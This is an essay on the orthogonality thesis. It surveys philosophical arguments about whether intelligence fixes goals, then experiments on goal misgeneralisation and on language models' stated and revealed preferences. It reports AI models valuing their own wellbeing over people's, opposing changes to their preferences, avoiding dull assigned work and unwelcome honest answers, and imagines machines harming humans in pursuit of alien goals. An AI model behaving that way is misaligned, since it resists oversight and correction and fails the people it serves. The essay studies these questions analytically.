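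In a short summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. If the pattern is real, it may show that intelligence helps people act on a concern for others that they already have, but we can learn little from it about a mind that never had such concern.

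In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three other ways a machine might become benevolent: it might find kindness useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient, or unlikely unless designers deliberately brought it about.

Even if all four premises were true, the machine's values might still be foreign to humans, because the realist argument rules out only goals that conflict with morality. Bostrom considers what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism, which says that we should produce as much pleasure as possible, were true. A superintelligence might then convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be that arrangement, so it would destroy us too. Bostrom proposed a compromise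 in which the machine converts nearly the whole accessible universe but leaves us the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon also allow that human extinction might turn out to be the ethically best outcome, although they do not advocate it.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström a possibility between orthogonality and a single true morality. An agent's goals might change as it reflects, then settle on one of a limited number of stable goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, almost any goal is stable. If the realist argument is sound, probably only one is. If a few dozen are, designers could not give a machine just any lasting goal, but the goal it settled on would still depend on the one it started with.

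### Norms that come with being an agent

Kantians try to reach a similar conclusion without asking the machine to discover anything outside itself. They argue that anyone who acts is already committed to certain norms. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gave the best-known modern version. In outline, she reasoned as follows:

1. A reflective being can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so it cannot act without a reason.
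2. It finds its reasons in some conception of who it is, such as a mother, a citizen or a friend.
3. It could give up any one of these roles, but it needs some conception of itself in order to act at all. It has this need because of its *humanity*, by which she means its reflective nature.
4. So any reflective being that acts must value its own humanity.
5. Reasons are not private to the person who has them, so it must value the humanity of others too.

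A machine that could reflect on its impulses would have "humanity" in this sense, since the term doesn't depend on biology. If the argument works, a reflective paperclip-making machine has already committed itself to respecting us, whether or not it knows this.

Korsgaard (2019), in *Constitutivism and the virtues*, derives two norms from the idea of action itself. An agent must be effective, so it must take suitable means to its ends. It must also be autonomous, meaning its behaviour must be its own doing and not merely the product of forces inside it. From this she derives Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles everyone could adopt. She calls such norms *constitutive standards*, which a thing must meet to some extent to be an agent at all, just as an object that cannot cut anything is not a knife. Philosophers call this approach *constitutivism*.

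Armstrong mentions a related proposal for machine ethics by the computer scientist András Kornai. It is based on the work of Alan Gewirth, who argued that consistency requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of all others.

Enoch, who also defends moral realism, thinks that no argument of this kind can succeed. In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), he imagined a *shmagent*, a being much like an agent except that it lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells it that nothing without that aim counts as an agent, it can reply that it doesn't mind not being one. The rules of chess require players to move bishops diagonally, but that gives someone who doesn't care about playing chess no reason to do so. Enoch argues that the rules of agency likewise bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that the rules cannot supply that reason.

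Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, everything else we do intentionally, including giving up chess, is also an exercise of agency. Second, a player can stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth playing, but nobody can stop being an agent to consider whether to be one, because considering reasons is itself an exercise of agency. Even a person contemplating suicide is weighing reasons for and against it. A shmagent who demands a reason to become an agent is therefore already acting as one.

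Other philosophers reject Enoch's question. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent.

Ferrero's reply is good against a shmagent who wants to argue. But he accepts that there can be beings who are completely indifferent to agency in his sense, and denies only that they can challenge its standards by rational argument. The paperclip machine could be a shmagent of this kind, because it can build factories without challenging those standards or ever asking for a reason.

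A capable machine is more likely to count as an agent, at least in part, on Ferrero's account. He describes agency as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons and to ask for and give them. The machine responds to reasons for buying one kind of steel over another, and it might discuss them with other machines. But Ferrero leaves aside whether a substantive norm such as respect for people follows from agency, and some critics think agency is too thin a basis for one.

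Suppose someone found a valid derivation. To be believable, it would have to allow agents to meet the standards imperfectly, since people often act badly and are still agents. If a human embezzler can violate the categorical imperative and remain an agent, so can a machine. Korsgaard's argument would then show that the machine was acting against a commitment of its own, which is a serious criticism, but not that such a machine could not exist or would be bad at making paperclips.

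### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon accept that intelligence can serve any goal, provided that "intelligence" means only skill at achieving goals. They object to the way people use this claim to argue that AI is dangerous. They set out the usual argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
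3. So superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction.

In their view, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. We find it plausible that a superintelligence would escape our control because we picture an agent like ourselves with far more general intelligence. The premise that intelligence can go with any goal seems plausible because we are thinking of instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find the means to a given goal without questioning that goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

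Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both concern general intelligence, the machine should be able to reconsider its goals, as people can. If both concern instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how the machine becomes dangerous. A chess program may play better than any human and know nothing about the world beyond the board. To threaten anybody, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone unplugs it. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, and people do it easily. An adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can widen its frame enough to consider its electricity supply would not also consider whether winning is worthwhile.

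Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that plays the board game Go. People who fear AI expect the program to think that it could win by bribing its opponent, and that it should therefore rob a bank to pay the bribe. They do not expect it to think that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first kind of thought but not the second.

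Häggström replies that calling a thought "accessible" to a machine is ambiguous, because it could mean that the machine can consider the thought or that it can also conclude the thought is true. A superintelligent program can consider anything we can, including the idea that killing people is bad, but it need not accept that idea. Greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program takes "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins", killing people is not bad in that sense when it doesn't affect the number of wins.

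Häggström also answers four possibilities that Müller and Cannon raise: a superintelligence might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but not do so, reflect and never change them, or change them and not act on the new ones. He rules out the first because a superintelligence can do whatever we can, and the last because, on his account, an AI's goal is whatever it acts towards. He thinks nobody knows how often such a machine would reflect, but that it would rarely change its goals when it did, because it would judge the alternatives by its present goal.

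The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than maximising paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer was somewhat circular, since it assumes that a fixed final goal is possible, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

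Häggström's argument about equivocation is the stronger one. The division between the Go program's thoughts depends on whether their subject affects its chances of winning. Electricity does, so thinking about it changes what the program does. Honour usually does not, so the program can think about it and carry on as before. The argument for danger requires only one kind of intelligence, the ability to understand and plan in every domain, which is general enough for robbing banks. Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals, but this shows only that some general intelligences do so.

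His argument does not show that a machine *would* keep its goal. He says that the machine must judge alternatives by its present goal, which assumes that no other standard could influence it. A moral realist who accepts all four premises believes that there is such a standard. Häggström recognises this and concludes that the realist view, which he thinks deserves some probability, lowers the risk without removing it.

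He is less convincing about why people are so much more flexible than his machine. He suggests that we search for the meaning of life because we are confused about what we want, and that the machine is merely clearer about its goals. Dung proposes instead that people's final goals are basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which they never revise. But then most of what people live for, including their children's happiness, would be only a means to satisfying those drives, and hunger strikers show that other aims can override a basic drive. Dung also suggests, more simply, that intelligence and goals may be independent in machines even if they are not in humans.

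### A moral examination

In Legg and Hutter's framework, answering moral questions can be a task like any other. In one possible environment, an examiner asks moral questions and rewards the agent for each correct answer. We can grant the moral realist that there are moral truths and that the examiner knows them all. In two other environments, the agent runs a workshop beside a river. One rewards it for keeping the water clean and the other for dumping waste. The agent can tell at the start which of the three environments it is in.

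| | Moral examination | Workshop that rewards clean water | Workshop that rewards dumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that never dumps waste | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent that does whatever pays | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both agents explain perfectly in the examination why poisoning a river is wrong. The reward-seeking agent still dumps waste when it is rewarded for doing so, and it gets the higher overall score however we weight the three environments. Under Υ, an agent therefore gains credit for moral expertise but loses credit for acting on it when wrongdoing is rewarded. AIXI, which has the highest possible score, would behave like the agent in the bottom row once it had learned what each environment rewards.

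Also, the examination tests only whether an agent can learn which answers bring reward. Those answers are true only because we assumed the examiner is infallible. If the examiner had made a mistake, the highest-scoring agent would learn to repeat it.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success at whatever the environment rewards. Their measure leaves out conscience by definition, so it can't show that intelligence and morality are independent. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the underlying assumption the "instrumentality thesis" and argue that adopting it is a choice about values. They compare "intelligence" to "health". Both words praise what they describe, so anyone who defines them has to decide what is worth praising. For intelligence, they say, that decision is partly about whether we want machines that are completely subservient or machines that can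 help people decide which goals are worth pursuing.

Anyone who used the Legg–Hutter definition to refute a moral realist would therefore be assuming what they set out to prove, and so would a realist who defined intelligence to include good judgement about goals.

The example still shows, regardless of the definition, that an agent can without contradiction answer moral questions correctly and then do whatever benefits it most. People who have studied ethics sometimes act this way. To rule out such an agent at the highest levels of ability, a realist needs a fact about minds that would prevent it, and the arguments from moral knowledge and from agency have not established one.

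Dung suggests that opponents of orthogonality would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He sees some evidence against this in *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding it, because the method works with almost any reward that is not too rare. In older experiments, game-playing programs became very good at scoring points through useless behavior, such as moving in circles forever. He treats the reward as the system's final goal, which is open to doubt, since an agent can be good at earning reward without wanting it. He also leaves open whether just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

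## Whether limits on computation tie goals to intelligence

AIXI can pursue almost any goal because its definition keeps goals and beliefs in separate terms, and because it never runs out of computing power. Any real machine has limited computing power, so it has to choose what to compute. It learns its concepts and may have to replace the ones it started with. It is also part of the world it acts on, so it can damage itself or meet copies of itself. If these limits make goals and beliefs depend on each other, some goals might be hard for an intelligent machine to keep.

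### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI forms beliefs about everything except itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, instead describe an ideal agent with beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. It therefore predicts its own next action as well as its next observation, and it can learn something about the rest of the world from its own actions.

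Suppose two copies of one program play a game in which each must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A standard agent reasons that its choice cannot affect the other copy's. Defecting then earns it 2 more points than cooperating if the other cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

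An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. If p is the probability that the two choose alike, then

value of cooperating = 3p

value of defecting = p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

The agent cooperates when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself, which is almost certain to make the same choice. Meulemans and colleagues don't have to assume that other agents are similar. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two dissimilar agents, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it more weight.

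The agents' predictions are reliable only if the true universe is among those they consider. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains agents that are predicting one another. The agents meet it with *reflective oracles*, a mathematical construction that lets them form consistent predictions about each other.

This is a real change in the theory of ideal agents, but it does little to restrict their goals. The points in the game could be paperclips, and two copies of a paperclip machine would cooperate for the same reason as before. The theory connects an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the world, but it doesn't connect either to what the agent wants.

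### When an agent's concepts change

An agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists. If the agent has a goal about something in that model, it may not know what to do when it adopts a better model that leaves the thing out. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a machine that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The machine then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. It has to work out what its goal means in the new model before it can plan.

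AIXI avoids the problem because its reward arrives through the same channel whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

He proposes translating the goal. Let U be the utility function over states of the old model, and let φ be a mapping that matches each state of the new model with a state of the old one, or with several states that each have a probability. The agent then values a new state s at

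U′(s) = expected value of U(φ(s))

To choose φ, he asks that each model be able to simulate the other. The agent could start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict what an action would do, and translate the result back. The answer should be as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also agree as far as possible about what the agent will see.

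De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

No perfect translation exists, because the agent needs three steps to cross the old corridor and four to cross the new one. De Blanc's program searched for the closest match, and the first two columns below show the best result from ten runs. The third column translates the agent's actual goal. The last column translates an invented goal, which is to stand in the third place from the left.

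| New place | Matching old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The actual goal carries over well, and the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. Even here, de Blanc mentions another possible answer, that the agent should stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it thought, though he considers this a stretch.

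The invented goal does worse because it doesn't determine which mapping the agent should use. In the old corridor, the third place was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, so the goal didn't need to specify which description mattered. In the new corridor, the middle place is two steps from the left end and the fourth place is one step from the right end. De Blanc's mapping sends the agent to the fourth place, but a mapping that matched the middle place entirely with the old third place would make the middle just as good.

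It also doesn't tell the agent how to measure how close two models are. De Blanc used a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and his program found several solutions that no small change could improve. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

*What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes a circular problem that makes choosing an ontology harder. How good a concept is depends on the agent's goal, but the agent can state its goal only in concepts it already has, so it has to build each new ontology from the one before.

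A paperclip machine could probably still recognise ordinary paperclips, whatever theory of physics it adopted. Borderline cases are more troublesome, because a machine that maximises the number of paperclips will make whatever counts as one and takes the fewest resources. If a loop of wire a few atoms wide counts under its new concepts, it may switch to producing those loops, which its earlier self might not have recognised as paperclips. Its goal would then have changed without becoming any closer to human goals.

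### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that limits of this kind tie goals to intelligence without determining them. She rejects strong orthogonality, the claim that a goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. She also rejects what she calls the *diagonality thesis*, the claim that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. Her own *obliqueness thesis* is that an agent cannot be neatly divided into values that stay the same and beliefs that converge. Some parts of an agent change as it becomes more intelligent, but different agents can end up with different goals.

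The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as lines at right angles. If 90 degrees means the two are independent and 0 means goals converge completely, Taylor's rough guess is 3 degrees, while one reader guessed 60. Taylor admits it is unclear what the number would measure.

Taylor first argues that no real agent in a complex world has enough computation to maximise expected utility perfectly, so unintelligent agents will tend to have conflicting preferences. Intelligent agents have a reason to remove the conflicts. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have their first drink back and be three pence poorer. She concludes that some preferences go more naturally with high intelligence than others.

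That seems right, but it restricts only how an agent's preferences fit together. A machine that always prefers more paperclips to fewer has no conflicting preferences to remove.

One reader asked why an agent's goals should be within its computing power at all, since people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor answered that she had a different limit in mind. An animal with too simple a brain will not have the values of a social animal, and an animal that can't do mathematics will not value mathematical beauty. Bostrom had already allowed for this limit on stupid agents, and it does not stop a clever agent from having a simple goal.

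Taylor also argues that a difference in values can offset a difference in beliefs, leaving behaviour unchanged. For the woman deciding about her umbrella, leaving it at home scored 7 and carrying it scored 8 when the chance of rain was 30 per cent. Suppose a second woman doubles the odds of rain, which raises its probability to about 46 per cent, but cares half as much about whatever happens when it rains. Her scores are about 5.4 for leaving the umbrella and 6.2 for carrying it. Both are lower by the same factor, so she makes the same choice as the first woman, and would do so whatever the forecast. Taylor reasons that since beliefs obviously depend on intelligence, and behaviour alone can't distinguish them from values, values probably depend on it too.

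She considers this one of her weaker arguments. It shows that an observer can't find the line between a machine's utility function and its world model by watching the machine's behaviour. But a designer who stores the two in separate files has still drawn that line.

Her most technical argument uses *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market that more and more programs join. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and the market's probability for such a statement could end up almost anywhere. But the probability does move from its starting point as the bets gradually make it more consistent with other beliefs. If an agent used the algorithm to judge how good outcomes are, its judgements would shift with further thought but still not converge to one answer.

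A reader objected that strong orthogonality already allows for this. If the best way to make paperclips depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics, an agent that changes its mind about the problem has learned something about how to make paperclips. The objection works when the agent is uncertain about means, but not when it is unsure what its goal refers to, as the machine in the corridor was.

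Taylor's best case against strong orthogonality therefore rests on changing concepts. More intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies and must express their goals in them, so their goals will vary with their intelligence. She thinks paperclips make the most sense as a goal around human-level intelligence and become less natural above it.

Another reader replied that someone may still find a general method for translating goals from any ontology to any other, and that the lack of one today is weak evidence that none exists. Taylor answered that a faithful translation needs a new model that agrees with the old one and only adds detail. New theories in physics have not met this condition. Choosing the translation that distorts the old goal least would require a measure of distortion, and she regards any such measure as another preference that reason cannot supply.

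She is right that something besides the old goal has to settle the translation. But a designer could supply that too, by building in a rule like de Blanc's from the start. The machine would then have a definite goal under every ontology the rule covered, even if someone else would have chosen a different rule. Weak orthogonality can still hold in that case. One reader argued that it does, and that an agent of any intelligence should be able to have any coherent goal about things that closely match reality.

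Limits on computation are a bigger problem for strong orthogonality. A machine must do extra work to keep a goal as its concepts change, beyond the work of achieving it, and some goals will need more of this extra work than others. Nobody has measured how much. If it took a thousandth of the machine's effort, strong orthogonality would be strictly false but close enough to true for most purposes.

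### Nick Land's claim that intelligence values its own growth

The philosopher Nick Land defends something near the diagonality thesis. He holds that Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are the only final goals that matter, though they are usually thought to be means to other ends. He argues that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. He thinks the greatest of these drives is the drive to become more intelligent.

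*Of Machines and Monkeys* illustrates the disagreement using the example of people who accumulate resources as an end in itself. A believer in orthogonality will say that these people have confused a means with an end, and must then explain which end is highest and why. Land denies that any end is above the drives.

Land adapts Yudkowsky's story in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he could not foresee without that intelligence. Land thinks that anyone who refuses this pill puts something above thought, and cannot defend the refusal by thinking without conceding Land's point.

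It is not clear why. A paperclip machine can trust its reasoning throughout and still decline the pill, because it calculates that an unknown new goal would probably lead to fewer paperclips. It might also look for a slower way to improve itself that lets it check its goal at each stage. Land's critics add that the drives are no evidence against orthogonality, because the thesis's defenders already expect a paperclip machine to seek intelligence as a means of making paperclips.

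*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay of April 2026, strengthens Land's view by recasting it as a claim about competition. It concedes that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip machine is possible, but argues that machines that value intelligence for its own sake would gradually displace it. To keep its goal, the paperclip machine would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip through every change in its understanding of physics, refuse improvements that would alter the goal, and fight off rivals that have no such burden.

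A small burden can decide a long contest. Suppose two populations of machines start out equal, but one grows 1 per cent less in each generation because it spends effort on its goal. After 100 generations it makes up about 27 per cent of the total, and after 500 it makes up less than 1 per cent. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument and compares an AI with an initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stand for some time but never rights itself once it falls.

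The calculation requires two competing populations. A machine without rivals gives up the same 1 per cent and carries on making paperclips. The April essay treats this as the main difficulty for its case, and replies that a machine in sole control would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for new threats. Those tasks require intelligence, but a machine that wanted intelligence only as a means would have the same reason to do them.

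Selection also needs variation. If machines find and correct errors in their copies, few descendants will have altered goals for competition to favour. Engineers copying files have this kind of control, which parents lack over the genes they pass on.

Even strong selection need not favour intelligence. One commenter on the essay pointed to ants, which do very well without much of it, and suggested that vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few clever ones. Another observed that thinking uses energy, so competition should remove any intelligence whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. The result could be swarms of probes just clever enough to spread through space and consume what they find. Defenders of Land's view answer that intelligence also helps an agent obtain energy, as the success of humans suggests. Both effects are real, and which one prevails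 depends on what is left to discover. Once the useful discoveries have run out, an agent that keeps spending energy on more intelligence is also at a disadvantage.

### Values from evolution

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that values begin with *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A living thing rebuilds its own parts from food and energy, and dies if it stops. Natural selection eliminated creatures that did not act to keep this process going. It also gave the survivors what the psychologist Donald Campbell called *vicarious selectors*, internal checks that reject a bad action before it can kill. For instance, an animal may spit out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter.

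This account makes it hard to imagine an animal whose intelligence developed apart from any values. But it explains only the values of staying alive and reproducing, which a spider has as much as a person does. Evolution on another planet might produce intelligent creatures that feared death but shared none of our other values.

Heylighen does not think today's AI systems have even these values. He describes language models as systems that produce things for others, with goals that come from their users and no drive to preserve themselves, but he also credits them with remarkable intelligence. If both statements are true, a system can become intelligent without the struggle to survive that gave animals their values, and the evolutionary argument does not by itself apply to machines.

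Heylighen's second argument is meant to cover every intelligence. Someone buying an ordinary product might consider its price, safety, beauty and reliability, among other things. If there are 24 such criteria, each simply met or not met, they produce almost 17 million combinations, and the weights people give to the criteria depend on one another. No computer could work through every possible outcome of a real decision, so an agent needs values to determine what is relevant. He concludes that an intelligence separated from values would get lost among the possibilities, a difficulty known as the *frame problem*.

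Agents need some way to ignore most of what they could consider, and the goal of making paperclips provides one. It makes the price of steel relevant and the colour of the factory walls irrelevant, and the machine can learn from experience which other facts tend to matter. It does not have to assign a value to every state of the world in advance, any more than a chess player has to examine every possible game. The 24 criteria show that human preferences are hard to write down, but a count of paperclips has only one criterion.

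In Heylighen's view, language models solve the problem differently. They absorb human values along with human knowledge from the writing they learn from, so they can focus on what people find relevant. This is the only argument here that leads towards human goals in particular, and it depends on the choice of training material. A machine that learned what was relevant by running simulated factories would not absorb human values this way. Knowing what people find relevant also differs from caring about it, and only experiments on trained systems can show to what extent systems that know it also care about it.

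Human goals are also no safer than other goals when a machine's concepts change. "Pain", "consent" and "person" are at least as hard to find in fundamental physics as "paperclip", and people disagree far more about their borderline cases. Taylor accepts this. She thinks a superintelligence could not share human values as they now stand, and she denies that obliqueness would make it morally good. If goals are hard to carry from one set of concepts to the next, a machine may lose its concern for people sooner than it would lose a concern for paperclips.

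## What trained AI systems show about intelligence and values

Machines with human values can't prove that intelligence rules out foreign ones, however many such machines there are, because a single highly intelligent machine with a final goal that no human shares would be a counterexample. Today's language models may have absorbed human values from the text they were trained on, as Heylighen suggests, and developers then train them further to give answers that people like. Any human values these models have may therefore come from their training rather than their intelligence.

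It is also difficult to prove that a highly intelligent machine could have values wholly foreign to human ones, because someone would have to show that the machine was highly intelligent, that it wanted something for its own sake, and that no human wants it that way. The best-known early experiment produced a program with an odd goal but very little intelligence.

### The agent that went right

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right. They tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

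This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. The designers' reward was correct, but going right earned the same amount as going to the coin in every training level.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a later rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

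Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three other games.

| Game | What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin at the right end | The coin could be anywhere | Went to the right end |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching cheese in the top right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
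| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | It could choose a red line or a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, with two chests for every key | There were two keys for every chest | Collected keys it had no use for |

The last agent seems to have come to value keys for their own sake. It needed a key to open each chest, so when keys were scarce it did well by collecting every one it saw. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues compare this to people, who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

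Even in a game this simple, it was hard to tell whether the CoinRun agent's goal was to head right or to reach the wall at the end of each level. To find out, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so the wall was not its goal. But the agent also had a second component, the *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, so the two components had learned different things from the same training.

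The problem was easy to fix once the researchers knew about it. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But designers can only vary features they have thought of, and less artificial tasks have many more features that happen to correlate with reward.

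The CoinRun experiment supports the claim that an AI trained for one goal can learn to pursue a different one competently, which matters for how likely foreign values are. It provides little evidence about whether a general intelligence could have such values, because the agent could only play one game and its learned goal of going right barely counts as a value.

### Asking language models what they prefer

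Language models are much more general, and researchers can ask them about their preferences. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. They showed more than twenty models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually repeated each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models tend to choose one letter regardless of which outcome it labels.

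They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

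Utilities predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also contradicted themselves less, with fewer cycles such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

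Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians'. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were generally more opposed to having their preferences reversed in future, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not mean current models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion. They discounted future money along the same kind of curve as people do.

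The ten-to-one figures need some care, because nobody asked the model to trade ten lives for one and watched it agree. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

A weak preference between countries can produce a large exchange rate when the curve is flat, meaning that a is small. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a). With invented figures of 0.2 for a and 0.46 for d, the rate is about ten to one. Yet with a variance of 0.5 for each outcome, the model would choose the favoured country only about 68 per cent of the time when one life was at stake on each side.

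### How stable are the answers?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the question's format had produced the ranking of countries. They gave GPT-4o pairs of countries from the same list of 11 and asked whose lives it preferred to save. It ranked some countries above others when the scale had four answers and no neutral option, but when they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it chose that every time.

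They found similar instability in two other tests. In one, they gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had already answered, then reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In the other, models judged job applicants' cover letters, and asking them for reasons first could change which style of letter they favoured.

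In earlier checks of their own, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs, and the rankings stayed much the same. They also argue that always answering "A" reflects indifference when a model has to choose, so they average over both orders of the options.

Both sets of results can be right. An average over many forced choices may be stable even if each answer depends on the format, and a model that leans slightly towards one option can still report no preference when allowed to. The neutral answer may not be the more honest one, because developers train models to avoid saying that some people's lives are worth less. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their experiment is not an exact repeat. It still makes it hard to claim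 that GPT-4o had a settled policy of trading American lives for Japanese ones.

When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from a particular country would, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a better prompt, the ratio was still 1.94. The researchers describe the answers as erratic, so the gap is not evidence of foreign values, or of values of any kind.

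Taken at face value, the rankings in *Utility Engineering* still concern things humans value. People care about lives, wellbeing, money and power, and many have valued foreigners' lives unequally or put themselves first. The model's rankings weigh these things in ways most people would reject, but the ends are the same. However, people wrote all 500 outcomes, so the method could hardly have detected a preference for something no human had thought of.

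### Giving models real tasks

A better test is to make models act on their choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models from ten developers a choice between two tasks and required them to start on the one they chose. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Many of the models tended to avoid tedious work. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, they chose the shorter one more often when the task was dull, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative and of similar length, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was usually larger in more capable models.

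The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that, other things being equal, a model would choose such a question only about one time in seven. Nearly all the models most liked "leisure" questions, which the researchers designed to elicit the sort of thing models produce when they can write whatever they like. The models wrote 400 essays with that freedom, and another model labelled 84 per cent of them "contemplative". The most common subjects were memory and attention.

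Wang and colleagues suggest that developers did not intend many of these preferences. A company that sells help with dull work has no reason to want a model that dislikes such work. They compare the preferences to people's private tastes, which neither serve nor threaten anyone else.

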